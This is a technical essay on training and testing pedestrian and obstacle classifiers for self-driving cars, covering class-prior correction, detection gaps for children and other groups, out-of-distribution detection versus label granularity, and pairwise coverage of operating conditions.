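The mix of classes also changes with place and time. For example, children are much more common outside a school at three in the afternoon than on a ring road at midnight. *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (2025) proposes a way to keep updating the estimate of this mix during operation.

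In their own tests, Sipka and colleagues improved the accuracy of a classifier trained on web images by 1.1 per cent and that of a plant species classifier by 3.4 per cent. They counted every error equally, which is reasonable for plants, so these gains come only from correcting for class frequency.

### Resampling, loss weighting and logit adjustment

Resampling changes how often the network sees each class. To raise the 100 images of people in a million frames to a tenth of the training set, a developer can repeat each one about 1,100 times, but the network may then memorise them. The developer can instead keep only 900 of the other 999,900 frames, but this discards nearly everything the recordings contain about ordinary roads, including the shadows and tarpaulins that the network must learn not to mistake for people.

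Loss weighting keeps every image and multiplies its loss, $-\log p_y$, by a weight $w_y$ for its class. As *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) explains, the weights then determine the prior contained in the outputs:

$$\tilde\pi_k = \frac{w_k\,\pi^T_k}{\sum_j w_j\,\pi^T_j}.$$

If people lying in the road have a natural share of 1 in 10,000, giving their images a weight of 1,111 raises the effective prior to 1 in 10, as repeating the images does. The designer must use this effective prior in the correction, not the share of images in the folder. The network still has only 100 examples to learn from, and each now causes a very large adjustment every time it appears, which can make training unstable.

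Logit adjustment leaves the images and the loss alone and changes the scores (also called logits) afterwards. In the form given by *Long-Tailed Partial Label Learning via Dynamic Rebalancing* (2023), one subtracts the logarithm of the training prior from each score. A more general version has a strength $\tau$:

$$z'_k = z_k - \tau \log \pi^T_k.$$

When $\tau = 1$, the adjustment adds $-\log 0.0001 = 9.21$ to the score for the person lying in the road and almost nothing to the score for the common class. This is the same as the prior correction for a world where all classes are equally common. Developers can also add $\log \pi^T_k$ to the scores during training and leave it out when the network is in use, which forces the network to learn a wider margin for rare classes. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) argues that class counts may not match the prior a network has learned, and estimates that prior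 from the network's predictions instead.

All three techniques can improve recognition of the rare class but worsen recognition of the common ones. *Long-Tail Temporal Action Segmentation with Group-wise Temporal Logit Adjustment* (2024) describes $\tau$ as a trade-off between ordinary error, which common classes dominate, and balanced error, the average of the classes' error rates. A classifier that finds 95 per cent of people lying in the road and raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of other frames has a balanced error of 5 per cent, but in operation it raises about 500 false alarms for each person. A classifier that always answers "no person" has a balanced error of 50 per cent and an ordinary error of 0.01 per cent. A designer cannot judge from either measure whether the car will brake sensibly, because neither accounts for the harm caused by each kind of mistake.

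Most of the evidence on calibration comes from outside computer vision. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) compares several methods using classifiers built from decision trees, on five datasets in which the common class was 1.9 to 70 times as frequent as the rare one. Discarding common examples seriously damaged calibration, and the damage grew with the imbalance, though at the most extreme ratio the main problem was that too few examples were left. SMOTE, which creates new rare examples by blending existing ones, did less harm. The prior correction repaired the damage from discarding but not from SMOTE, because blending changes what the rare class looks like, and the formula holds only if that stays the same.

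Work on medical risk scores supports the same conclusion. *Tipping the Balance* (2026) cites earlier simulations in which resampled models strongly overestimated the chance of the rare outcome, and a comparison in which standard recalibration couldn't fully correct this. But models can also be miscalibrated without resampling. In the experiments of *Calibrate* (2022), predictions for the rare class became more overconfident as the imbalance grew. I think these findings are compatible if one cause is the wrong prior, which the formula can correct, and the other is too few examples, which only more images can fix.

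### Choosing images by collision risk

Instead of deciding by hand which cases are dangerous, a developer can calculate it. Corso, Katz and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems*, did this for an aircraft that uses a camera to spot other aircraft and climbs or descends to avoid them. Their method starts from a risk function $\rho(s,\epsilon)$, the expected future cost of making the perception error $\epsilon$ in situation $s$, given how the aircraft's controller would respond. A situation includes the other aircraft's relative height, how fast that height is changing, and the time left before the two come too close horizontally. The weight of a situation is

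$$w(s) = \max_{\epsilon}\rho(s,\epsilon) - \rho(s,0),$$

the extra risk of the worst error compared with no error. If a collision is unavoidable, both terms are high and the weight is low, since detecting the other aircraft would no longer help. The weight is highest when there is just enough time left to escape.

The researchers trained a baseline detector on 10,000 simulated images, with the other aircraft placed evenly across the field of view. They trained a second detector on situations drawn in proportion to $w(s)$. They also tried adding the risk to the loss, so that the detector became more confident where a miss would matter most. They then simulated 1,000 encounters that would each end in a near-collision (within 50 metres vertically and 100 metres horizontally) if the aircraft did nothing. Compared with the baseline, the risk-driven images alone reduced near-collisions by 33 per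 cent. The new loss alone reduced them slightly, and the two together reduced them by 37 per cent.

So most of the benefit came from the choice of images. However, the baseline was an even spread of positions rather than a sample of real air traffic, so the experiment doesn't directly compare typical with risk-driven data. Both training and testing were done in simulation, with aircraft flying in straight lines. Corso and colleagues also left false alarms out of the risk, reasoning that they make the aircraft less efficient but don't cause collisions. On a busy road, however, false alarms can cause collisions.

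A carmaker using this method would concentrate on people the car still has time to stop for. At 44 mph, the speed of the Uber car in Tempe, a car braking at 7 m/s² stops in about 28 metres, so a person slightly farther away would get a high weight. Someone 10 metres away should also keep a substantial weight, unlike an aircraft that can no longer avoid a collision, because braking late still reduces the car's speed at impact.

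Extra images alone may not be enough, as Embacher and colleagues found with rare road objects.

### Synthetic images of rare cases

Developers use rendered or generated images for some hazards, such as a person lying in front of a moving car, because staging them with real people would be too dangerous. These images cost little, come with exact labels, and can show the same person at every distance and in every kind of light. Synthetic examples don't always have to be realistic, as the artificial lumps that improved a lidar detector show. But that detector only had to learn that something was unfamiliar, whereas a network that must recognise a person needs examples that look like people.

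Synthetic images can also break the assumption behind the prior correction, much as SMOTE does. If nearly all the training images of people lying in the road are rendered and nearly all the others are photographs, the network can get a low loss by detecting signs of rendering, such as unusually smooth textures or the wrong kind of camera noise. It will then do well on rendered test images but miss real people. Including rendered images of empty roads removes this shortcut, since rendering no longer predicts the label. Developers still need real images of the hazard for testing, even if they have too few for training.

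### The mix within a class

Correcting the share of each class doesn't correct the mix of conditions inside it. If $c$ stands for a condition, such as night or a particular background,

$$p(x \mid k) = \sum_c p(c \mid k)\,p(x \mid c, k).$$

The shares $p(c \mid k)$ come from the training images, and the network can rely on the condition instead of the object, as the chest X-ray network relied on drains.

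Suppose only 1 in 50 of the pedestrians in training stands on the carriageway, with the rest on pavements and crossings, while half of the regions without a pedestrian show carriageway. A carriageway background then multiplies the odds of a pedestrian by $0.02/0.5 = 0.04$. For an object whose shape alone would justify a probability of 0.9, the probability drops to 0.26. This is correct if real roads have the same mix of pedestrians and backgrounds, but the classifier's misses are still concentrated among the people a car is most likely to hit. Raising the share of training pedestrians on the carriageway to 1 in 5 raises the output to 0.78. A developer can check for this dependence by testing the classifier on images of the same person against different backgrounds.

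### Gaps between groups of pedestrians

If the mix within a class matters, detectors should do worse on groups that are scarce in training. The most direct recent test used faces, not pedestrians. In *WIDER-FAIR*, Moussi, Ronval and colleagues (2026) labelled 16,256 images by perceived sex and four ethnic groups, then trained face detectors, leaving out one ethnic group at a time. Detection was worse for Black people's faces, and leaving them out of training widened the disparities more than leaving out any other group. This shows that the training mix can cause a gap, though removing a group entirely is a more extreme change than including too few examples of it.

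In *PMMA*, Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026) filmed volunteers using wheelchairs, walkers and canes in a Montreal car park, then trained seven detectors on nine categories of pedestrian. The best average precision was 72.2 per cent for people in self-propelled wheelchairs, 44.1 for pedestrians without an aid and 14.0 for cane users. The score for cane users is low largely because the detectors confused them with other pedestrians, as a cane is thin and hard to see. That confusion wouldn't affect a car that brakes for both, so these scores don't measure how many people it would miss. The volunteers were graduate students who took turns with three wheelchairs, two walkers and two canes, and they may move differently from people who need such aids.

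Detectors also miss pedestrians more often in some postures than in others. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, ran eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities. At a confidence threshold of 0.25, the detectors missed 22 per cent of them on average. The miss rate was 6.8 percentage points higher for people with their legs together than for people in mid-stride. It was 3.0 points higher for people seen from the side than for people seen from the front, and 6.3 points higher than for people seen from behind. A side view usually means the person is crossing the car's path. Hiding a knee, hip or ankle raised the miss rate by 21.1 points on average, compared with 4.7 for parts of the head, so someone standing behind a parked car is especially easy to miss.

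Scarcity doesn't explain all of this. The detectors missed people with straight elbows more often than people with a bent one, even though straight elbows were three times as common. Back views were slightly rarer than side views but easier to detect. However, these counts come from the test images, and the detectors had learned from other collections, where the proportions may differ. At a threshold of 0.75, more training on pedestrians reduced one general-purpose detector's gap between leg positions from 12.6 points to 6.8 but widened its gap between side and back views from 7.7 to 11.5.

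Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) made the broadest comparison by age, gender and skin tone in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, testing eight detectors on four driving datasets. They labelled age for 20,115 pedestrians and gender for 16,070, and had skin-tone labels for 3,513 in one American dataset. The table gives the average share of each group that the detectors missed.

| Group | Missed by day (%) | Missed at night (%) |
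|---|---|---|
| Adults | 18.80 | 37.72 |
| Children | 41.25 | 63.20 |
| Men | 17.24 | 33.20 |
| Women | 17.32 | 36.57 |
| Lighter skin | 27.31 | 47.17 |
| Darker skin | 27.16 | 44.01 |

Every detector missed children more often than adults, and this was by far the largest gap between groups. Across day and night, the detectors missed 43.89 per cent of children and 23.75 per cent of adults. The night figure for children is uncertain, since the percentages imply a sample of only 71. The difference between men and women was negligible by day, but at night six of the eight detectors missed women significantly more often.

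The studies disagree on skin tone. Li and colleagues found almost no difference on average, and the three detectors with a significant gap missed lighter-skinned people more often. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) summarises earlier studies that found worse detection of darker-skinned people, in one case especially at night. The studies used different detectors, and an average can hide gaps in opposite directions, so a developer can't assume from either result that a particular detector detects both groups equally well.

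The finding on children is older and more consistent. Brandão (2019), in *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, found higher miss rates for children in all 24 leading methods he examined. Children are scarce in driving data, making up only 591 of the 20,115 pedestrians with age labels in the 2023 study. They are also small, and Li and colleagues suggest that size is the cause. They note that children and undetected pedestrians both tend to have small bounding boxes, but this doesn't show whether size or scarcity is responsible. A better test would compare children with adults who appear equally tall in the image. A child of 1.1 metres at a distance of 30 metres fills as much of the image's height as an adult of 1.76 metres at 48 metres. If a detector misses the child more often, extra training images of children may well help. If it misses both equally often, the developer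 probably needs a sharper camera, or a car that drives more slowly where children are likely to be.

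## Whether a classifier can notice an object outside its labels

Collecting more images of children or wheelchair users helps only with hazards a developer has thought of. A car will also meet others, and it would be safer if the classifier flagged them instead of assigning them one of its labels. Engineers disagree about which label set makes unfamiliar objects easier to flag. Narrow classes might help, because a network that has learned many distinctions has more ways to pick out something odd. But broad classes leave fewer labels for a strange object to match by accident. Experiments have produced evidence for both views.

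### How detectors score an input

Most OOD detection methods compute one number from a trained classifier for each input and flag the input if that number is on the wrong side of a threshold. The simplest number is the highest softmax probability, which is 0.63 in the earlier example, where vehicle, pedestrian and bicyclist had scores of 2.0, 0.5 and 1.0. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) notes that this method still tends to match the best newer ones on standard tests.

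The softmax probability stays at 0.63 if all three scores fall by 10, but the energy score falls with them:

$$E(x) = \log \sum_{k} e^{z_k}$$

It is 2.46 for the original scores and −7.54 for the lowered ones. (Papers differ on the sign. With this one, a higher value means a more familiar input.)

Other methods use the layer before the scores, whose output is a list of numbers called features, $\phi(x)$. They record the average features $\mu_c$ of each class in the training images and measure how far a new input is from the nearest average:

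$$D(x) = \min_c\; (\phi(x)-\mu_c)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (\phi(x)-\mu_c)$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ describes how the features vary within a class, so a difference counts for less in a direction where ordinary images vary a lot. Nearest-neighbour methods measure the distance to the most similar training images instead of to the averages.

Researchers usually compare detectors by AUROC, which is another name for the AUC in the chest X-ray study. Here it is the chance that a random unlisted object gets a higher strangeness score than a random listed one. Suppose three listed objects score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and two unlisted ones score 0.5 and 0.9. The unlisted object scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 83 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

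AUROC covers all thresholds, but a car has to use a single one. A second measure sets the threshold so that 95 per cent of listed objects are accepted as familiar, then gives the share of unlisted objects that are accepted too. Researchers call this FPR95, a false positive rate, because they treat "familiar" as the positive answer. For a car it is a miss rate, the share of unlisted objects it fails to notice. At this threshold, a car that encounters 1,000 listed objects in an hour would also get about 50 false alarms.

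### Directions that training removes

Suppose a classifier receives only two measurements of each object, its width and how much fur it has, and learns to tell cars from pedestrians. Width separates the two classes, but neither has fur, so training doesn't reward the classifier for using the fur measurement. A deer seen from the front is about as wide as a pedestrian, so the classifier gives it the same output as a pedestrian.

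Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space*, a paper they have since revised, prove a general version of this for linear classifiers. They treat each class as a round cloud of points in a $d$-dimensional space, with centre $\mu_i$ and the same spread for every class. The differences between the centres span a subspace:

$$S = \mathrm{span}\{\mu_1-\mu_2,\ \mu_2-\mu_3,\ \dots,\ \mu_{k-1}-\mu_k\}$$

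With $k$ classes, this list contains $k-1$ differences, so $S$ has at most $k-1$ dimensions, which is three for Uber's four labels and 22 for the 23 classes in nuScenes. After training, the classifier's output depends only on the part of the input that lies in $S$. If the centre of a new class differs from that of a listed class only outside $S$, the two classes produce the same distribution of outputs, and no score based on those outputs can separate them.

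According to the theorem, longer label sets are better only if the classes differ in a variety of ways. Splitting vehicles by length into small cars, large cars, vans and lorries would put the centres almost on a line, so $S$ would hardly grow.

The proof follows the weight $W_{ij}$ that connects input direction $j$ to class $i$, for a direction in which all the centres coincide. The gradient of the loss is

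$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}} = \mathrm{Cov}(p_i, x_j) + \lambda W_{ij},$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. If both terms have the same sign as $W_{ij}$, every training step shrinks the weight towards zero. Long and colleagues assume this about the first term instead of proving it. They also assume that the average predicted probability is the same for every class throughout training, which is unrealistic for road data as uneven as nuScenes. The round clouds matter as well. If measurements vary together within a class, as height and width do in people, the best linear classifier may also use directions in which the centres coincide.

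The test of the theorem uses four classes in four dimensions, with centres at (2, 2, 2, 2), (2, −2, 2, 2), (−2, 2, 2, 2) and (−2, −2, 2, 2). Only the first two coordinates separate the classes. The points scatter around each centre with a standard deviation of 1, and a random rotation then mixes the coordinates so that the useful ones aren't obvious.

One new class has its centre at (2, 2, −2, −2), 5.7 standard deviations from the first class. The two clouds hardly overlap, but their centres share the first two coordinates, and the softmax score separated them with an AUROC of only 50.5 per cent, which is about chance. Another new class, at (0, 2, 2, 2), is just 2 standard deviations from the first class, but it differs in a direction the classifier uses, and the AUROC was 78.4 per cent. Across three scoring methods, the AUROC was between 49.5 and 51.6 per cent for new classes that did not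 differ inside $S$, and between 73.2 and 79.5 per cent for those that did.

A detector that measured distance in the original four dimensions would have caught the far class nearly every time. Long and colleagues left out methods that manipulate features because the example's inputs are already the ideal features. The example therefore shows a failure in the classifier's outputs, and a separate detector might not fail in the same way.

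### What the non-linear theorem leaves open

For non-linear networks, Long and colleagues separate the inputs that affect the correct answer from those that don't. If the average training loss is below $\varepsilon$, then the slope of the network's output along an irrelevant input $c$, within some region of the input space, satisfies

$$\left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial c}\right| \le \frac{4\,\varepsilon}{p_m\,P\,\kappa\,(b-a)^2}.$$

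Here $b-a$ is the width of the region along $c$, $P$ is the probability that a training input falls in the region, $p_m$ is the lowest density of $c$ there, and $\kappa$ is a constant that depends on the loss function. As the loss approaches zero, so does the slope. The proof requires the slope to be constant across the region and all the inputs to be independent, which the pixels in a photograph are not. Long and colleagues describe the theorem as a conceptual extension of the linear case.

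The bound is also too large to be useful where novelties tend to be, because there are hardly any training images there and $P$ and $p_m$ are close to zero. It implies that a well-trained network ignores irrelevant variation of the kinds found in its training images, but not that it ignores fur if no training image contained any.

Some evidence from real images suggests that training removes useful features as well as useful outputs. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used distances between features to detect dogs. The AUROC was 53.7 per cent, because the network's training had never required features that separate dogs from cats. They also point out that the network can confidently misclassify an unfamiliar object even when the object differs in features the network uses. For example, the network might label a dog a truck because the dog matches whatever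 distinguishes trucks from cars.

### Dog breeds and picture styles

ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, has 126 classes for breeds of dog. Long and colleagues used 100 as known breeds and held out the other 26. They trained two networks with 100 classes each. One had a single "dog" class that pooled the known breeds, plus 99 classes of other things. The other had a separate class for each known breed. They then tested how well each network's scores separated the known breeds from the 26 held-out ones.

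They ran a similar test on DomainNet, which has pictures of the same kinds of object in six styles, including paintings and quick drawings. They trained two networks on the same pictures, one to name the object and the other to name the style. These pictures covered 300 kinds of object in five styles, and the researchers kept another 50 kinds of object and the sixth style out of training. All the results below are for the highest softmax probability.

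| Classes in training | Novelty | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| "Dog" and 99 other things | New breeds | 51.4 |
| 100 breeds | New breeds | 74.0 |
| "Dog" and 99 other things | New objects, not dogs | 81.1 |
| 100 breeds | New objects, not dogs | 95.2 |
| 300 kinds of object | New objects | 75.1 |
| 5 styles | New objects | 51.4 |
| 300 kinds of object | New style (quick drawings) | 80.4 |
| 5 styles | New style (quick drawings) | 94.8 |

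The labels mattered more than the choice of detection method. For new breeds, all 15 methods had an AUROC of 50.0 to 53.0 per cent with merged breed labels, and 58.9 to 76.5 per cent with separate ones. The results were much the same when the test was repeated with different choices of breeds, and with nine random starts for the ten methods that need no extra training.

However, the two dog networks differ in more than whether the breeds are merged. One was trained on dogs and 99 other classes, while the other was trained only on dogs and could use all its capacity to distinguish breeds. This may account for some of the 23-point gap. A fairer test would train both networks on the full set of images, with 100 classes for one and 199 for the other. The result for objects other than dogs is even harder to interpret, since almost anything looks unfamiliar compared with a training set of only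 dogs. In DomainNet, both networks use the same pictures, but one has 300 classes and the other has five.

In another test in the same paper, Long and colleagues kept the images fixed, replaced each ImageNet label with its parent category and trained again. The best detection result fell on every set of novel objects they tried. This is probably their best evidence that narrow labels help detection, although the number of classes also changed.

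An AUROC near 50 per cent for new breeds isn't always a failure. A network that labels an unfamiliar breed "dog" is right, and a network trained on "person" should likewise give that label to the first wheelchair user it is shown. The danger is an unfamiliar object that fits a broad class but needs different treatment, such as a child in a pedal car that the network labels "vehicle".

### Detection with 50 classes and with 1,000

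The main evidence against long label sets is older and comes from *MOS* (Huang and Li, 2021). Huang and Li trained classifiers on between 50 and 1,000 classes chosen at random from ImageNet, with 700 images per class. The unfamiliar test images showed plants missing from ImageNet, outdoor scenes from two datasets, and close-up textures. With the threshold set to accept 95 per cent of the known images, the softmax score missed 17.34 per cent of the unfamiliar ones when there were 50 classes and 76.94 per cent when there were 1,000.

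In that experiment, the total number of images grew along with the number of classes. Huang and Li therefore repeated it with a fixed total of 35,000, which leaves 35 images per class when there are 1,000 classes. Detection got worse even faster as classes were added. The miss rate for plants rose by 56.74 points, compared with 42.34 before, and the miss rate for one of the scene collections rose from 14.45 to 88.02 per cent. So a shortage of images makes the problem worse but can't be the only cause.

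Their remedy was to put the classes into groups. They sorted the 1,000 classes into eight, such as animals, plants and artefacts, and gave each group its own softmax with an extra class called "others". During training, a picture of a dog counts as a dog in the animal group and as "others" in the remaining seven. The network thus learns what lies outside each group without any additional images. The strangeness score is the lowest probability of "others" in any group:

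$$s(x) = \min_{g}\; p^{\,g}_{\text{others}}(x)$$

With one group for people and one for vehicles, a pedestrian might get 0.05 for "others" in the people group and 0.97 in the vehicle group. The score is the lower of the two, 0.05. A deer might get 0.80 and 0.95, for a score of 0.80.

On the full 1,000 classes, the group method missed 39.97 per cent of the novelties on average, compared with 76.96 per cent for the softmax score and 54.30 per cent for the best older method. Accuracy on the known classes hardly changed (75.16 per cent against 75.20). The method needed meaningful groups, and missed 68.27 per cent of the novelties with eight random ones. The miss rate also rose when the same taxonomy was divided into more groups. It was 55.90 per cent with 85 groups and 81.42 per cent with 789, which was worse than with no groups.

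### Why both results can hold

Huang and Li state that all their experiments used a feature extractor pretrained on all of ImageNet, and in their main experiments they retrained only the final layer. Their 50-class network therefore seems to have started with features that could separate 1,000 classes, which gave it the advantages of narrow labels without the long list of possible answers. Long and colleagues trained from scratch, so the labels determined which features the network learned. Together, the results suggest that narrow labels improve the features, while a long list of classes makes the softmax score less reliable.

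A long list of classes makes the score less reliable because similar classes divide the probability between them, as "child" and "adult" did in the earlier example with the post. Suppose a classifier gives an ordinary adult 0.50 for "adult" and 0.45 for "child", and gives a deer 0.55 for "cyclist", with the rest spread over other classes. The deer has the higher top probability, so it is ranked as more familiar than the adult. Li and colleagues describe this as confusing uncertainty about which listed class applies with uncertainty about whether any of them does. Adding the probabilities for "adult" and "child" gives the adult 0.95 for "person", which correctly ranks the adult as more familiar than the deer.

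But grouping the probabilities can also hide a novelty. A classifier may give a new breed of dog a modest probability for each of several known breeds, and keeping those classes separate helps to reveal that none fits well. If the detector adds those probabilities, the total for "dog" is high and it doesn't flag the breed as new. Huang and Li chose novelties well outside all their classes, so their tests would not have shown this problem. A designer has to decide what should count as new before choosing how to group the scores.

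Novel objects are harder to detect when they resemble the listed classes. Fleischmann, Bennette and Inkawhich (2023), in *Establishing baselines and introducing TernaryMixOE for fine-grained out-of-distribution detection*, trained classifiers on variants of aircraft and held back whole manufacturers, single families such as the Airbus A340, or single variants such as the Boeing 737-400. All the detection methods did worst on the single variants. Methods that also trained on unrelated photographs as examples of the unknown were excellent at telling unfamiliar aircraft from things that aren't aircraft, but weak at telling unfamiliar aircraft from familiar ones.

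How finely the labels divide the training images may hardly affect whether a classifier notices images unlike any it was trained on. In *A noisy elephant in the room*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024) trained networks on the 50,000 small photographs in CIFAR-100's training set, using either 20 broad labels or 100 narrow ones. The novel images included house numbers, textures, satellite pictures and food. The best AUROC for the softmax score was 80.51 per cent with broad labels and 79.85 per cent with narrow ones. For the energy score, it was 82.74 per cent with broad labels and 81.41 per cent with narrow ones. Some other methods did better with broad labels, and others did better with narrow ones.

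The same paper tests how annotators' mistakes affect detection. Crowd workers mislabelled 26.4 per cent of the images when there were 20 classes and 40.2 per cent when there were 100. Training on their labels lowered the best AUROC for softmax by about 10 points, to 70.42 per cent with 20 classes and 70.92 per cent with 100. Labelling errors therefore affected AUROC far more than the choice between 20 and 100 classes did.

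A detector may miss novel objects even when the network's features distinguish them from known ones. Long and colleagues took networks trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes and trained a simple linear classifier to separate the features of known images from those of novelties. On one difficult set, the linear classifier reached an AUROC of 96.8 per cent, while the softmax score reached 72.1 and the best of ten detection methods reached 77.2. However, the linear classifier was trained on examples of the novelties, which a developer doesn't have in advance. Li and colleagues found that a distance method improved by more than 10 points on average when it used only the most helpful feature directions, but directions chosen for one kind of novelty made it worse at detecting other kinds.

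### Ignoring snow but noticing a deer

A car's classifier should recognise a pedestrian in falling snow even if all its training images were taken on dry days. It should also flag a deer as unfamiliar if it has no label for deer. The network therefore has to react to some changes in the image and ignore others, and it can learn which to ignore only from its labels and training images.

Long and colleagues tested how well networks trained to name objects in DomainNet could name objects in a new style and detect that the style was new. The networks detected the new style best when they named the fewest objects correctly. When the new style was quick drawings, the network named 14.5 per cent of the objects correctly, and its softmax score separated the drawings from familiar pictures with an AUROC of 80.4 per cent. For infographics, accuracy was 21.9 per cent and the AUROC was 76.2 per cent.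 For clip art, which resembles some of the training styles, accuracy was 61.7 per cent and the AUROC was 53.0 per cent.

Three styles is a small sample, but the pattern makes sense. A safety engineer would partly want this behaviour, because an alarm is useful mainly when the classifier is about to be wrong. It becomes a problem when a developer trains a network to ignore snow, fog and unusual clothing, and then expects it to report unusual conditions. A separate monitor would be better for that purpose, such as one that compares whole batches of field images with the training data.

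When a detector flags an image, it is also unclear whether the object is outside the labels or is a listed object that the classifier got wrong. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested how well detectors separate the two. Across 396 trained networks, the median AUROC of the softmax score was about 50 per cent, which is no better than chance. This may not matter for a car that slows down in either case, but an engineer deciding whether to add a new class or collect more images of an old one would have to inspect the flagged images by hand.

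### Detectors that learn from captions or without labels

A detector can also use features from a network trained on something other than the car's own labels. CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, can compare an image with the names of the listed classes. *SimLabel* (2025) adds the names of similar classes to each label, and reports better detection than an earlier CLIP method when the listed classes are closely related. *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) applies CLIP to parts of an object as well as the whole. It reports missing far fewer novel objects when they differ from the listed classes in a detail, such as a bird's plumage or legs, or in the arrangement of ordinary parts, such as a cup with its handle on the inside. A person pushing a bicycle is also an unusual arrangement of familiar parts, so the method is worth trying on road images.

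A network trained without the car's labels can also fail to detect novel objects. In *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?*, Yang, Yu and Desell (2025) consider networks that learn from unlabelled images by solving a substitute task, such as matching two altered copies of one picture. Suppose an image has two independent parts, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the substitute task depends only on $x_1$. They prove that the most compact features $z$ that are sufficient for the task satisfy $I(x_2; z) = 0$, so they carry no information about $x_2$. If a novel object differs from a listed class only in $x_2$, a detector built on those features can do no better than chance at telling them apart.

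A little information doesn't help much. When a novelty and a listed object are equally likely, Fano's inequality puts the minimum error rate at 50 per cent if the features carry no information about which one is present, and still at about 32 per cent if they carry a tenth of a bit. Real image features are seldom fully independent, and networks don't compress perfectly, so the theorem describes an extreme case. But Yang and colleagues found that existing methods did fail when the listed and unlisted classes came from the same collection of images, and that methods based on pretrained models such as CLIP failed in a similar way. This failure doesn't show up on ordinary benchmarks because they usually take the novelties from a different collection with a different overall look.

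On road data, the softmax score also did badly in the lidar test by Nekrasov and colleagues, where nearly all its alarms were false. But that test and DriveOSS compared detection methods, not label sets, so neither shows whether a carmaker should split the "person" label. A car would still need an obstacle channel that doesn't use classes for whatever the detector missed.

### A test for a driving label set

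A carmaker could answer the question for its own label set with one controlled experiment. It would choose several kinds of object to hold back, some close to listed classes (mobility scooters, people pushing bicycles) and some far from them (deer, fallen ladders). It would remove every image that contains one, even if the object is unlabelled in the background. It would then train the same network on the remaining images, once with broad labels and once with narrow ones, using the same amount of training each time.

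The carmaker should train a third network with as many classes as the narrow set, made by splitting each broad class at random. If this network does as badly as expected from Huang and Li's results, and the network with meaningful narrow labels does better, the number of classes and the distinctions between them have separate effects. The carmaker should also train each version both from scratch and from a pretrained network, because the two main studies differ on this point.

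For every network, the carmaker would compare single-class scores with scores added up within groups such as "person" and "vehicle". It should measure the share of held-back objects missed at a false-alarm rate passengers would accept, and report near and far novelties separately. It should also record how often a missed object got a label that would make the car act wrongly, because some wrong labels, such as "person" for a mobility scooter user, do little harm.

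Images of rare objects are scarce, which limits how precise the answer can be. With 200 independent images of one held-back kind, a measured miss rate of 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 7 points either way, so the test could confirm a gap as large as the one for dog breeds but not one of two or three points. The carmaker would also have to repeat the test with other objects held back, because a label set that helps the classifier notice deer may not help it notice ladders.

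## Whether a dataset can be shown to cover the operating conditions

A test set can only reveal failures in the conditions it contains. To find out which conditions are missing, developers turn the operational design domain into a data specification. The specification lists the attributes that matter in an image, such as the weather or the distance to the object, and the possible values of each. Developers then count the images they have for each combination of values.

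### From operating conditions to a list of images

Uber's operating domain in Tempe included any weather except heavy rain and snow. Nobody can check a folder of images against "any weather", so a specification needs separate values such as "clear", "light rain" and "fog". Choosing these values takes judgement, as choosing classes does. For some attributes the choice can be based on physics. Distance, for example, can sensibly be divided at the stopping distances for the speeds the car will drive.

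A small specification for pedestrians might look like this:

| Attribute | Values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Class | Adult, child, police officer, construction worker, person with a cane | 5 |
| Distance | Under 10 m, 10 to 20 m, 20 to 40 m, 40 to 70 m, over 70 m | 5 |
| Weather | Clear, light rain, heavy rain, snow, fog | 5 |
| Lighting | Daylight, dusk, night with street lamps, night without | 4 |
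| Posture | Standing, walking, crouching, lying | 4 |
| Occlusion | None, up to half, more than half | 3 |

These values form 6,000 combinations (5 × 5 × 5 × 4 × 4 × 3). Adding four types of road raises the number to 24,000. A million images of pedestrians would then average about 42 per combination, but most would show adults walking in clear daylight, and many combinations would have none.

Pairwise coverage is an easier target that developers have borrowed from software testing. It requires every pair of values to appear together in at least one image. An image of a child standing in fog covers "child and fog", "child and standing", "standing and fog" and 12 other pairs. The table has only 280 pairs, and 25 well-chosen images can cover them all. Adding the types of road raises the number of pairs to 384, whereas it quadruples the number of full combinations.

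But those 25 images contain at most 500 of the 1,598 possible combinations of three values, so a fault that needs three conditions at once can easily go unnoticed. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, reported a fault of this kind to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) says that a Zoox car moving at less than 0.5 m/s might not detect a person lying at certain spots right beside it. The fault depends on the person's posture, the person's position and the car's speed together. A developer could cover every pair of these conditions by testing a person lying beside a faster car, a person lying farther from a slow one, and a person standing beside a slow one, and still never test all three together.

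Coverage also depends on which conditions are listed. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, measured pairwise coverage for a network that marks railway track in images taken from trains. The test images covered 712 of 714 pairs, or 99.7 per cent. But the weather labels were only sunny, cloudy and rainy, so the absence of fog didn't lower the figure. Adding artificial fog to the test images reduced the network's mean IoU from 57.68 to 43.87 per cent, though real fog might have a larger or smaller effect. Sahu and Carlan also point out that a single image is enough to cover a combination.

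### How many images each combination needs

Suppose a classifier fails on a share $p$ of the images from one combination. If the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ of them is $(1-p)^n$. A developer who sees none can rule out any value of $p$ that would make such a clean result very unlikely. With 5 per cent as the limit,

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\,\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.$$

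For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, which gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After $n$ independent tests without a failure, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about $3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 images with no failures, or about 4,700 with one failure.

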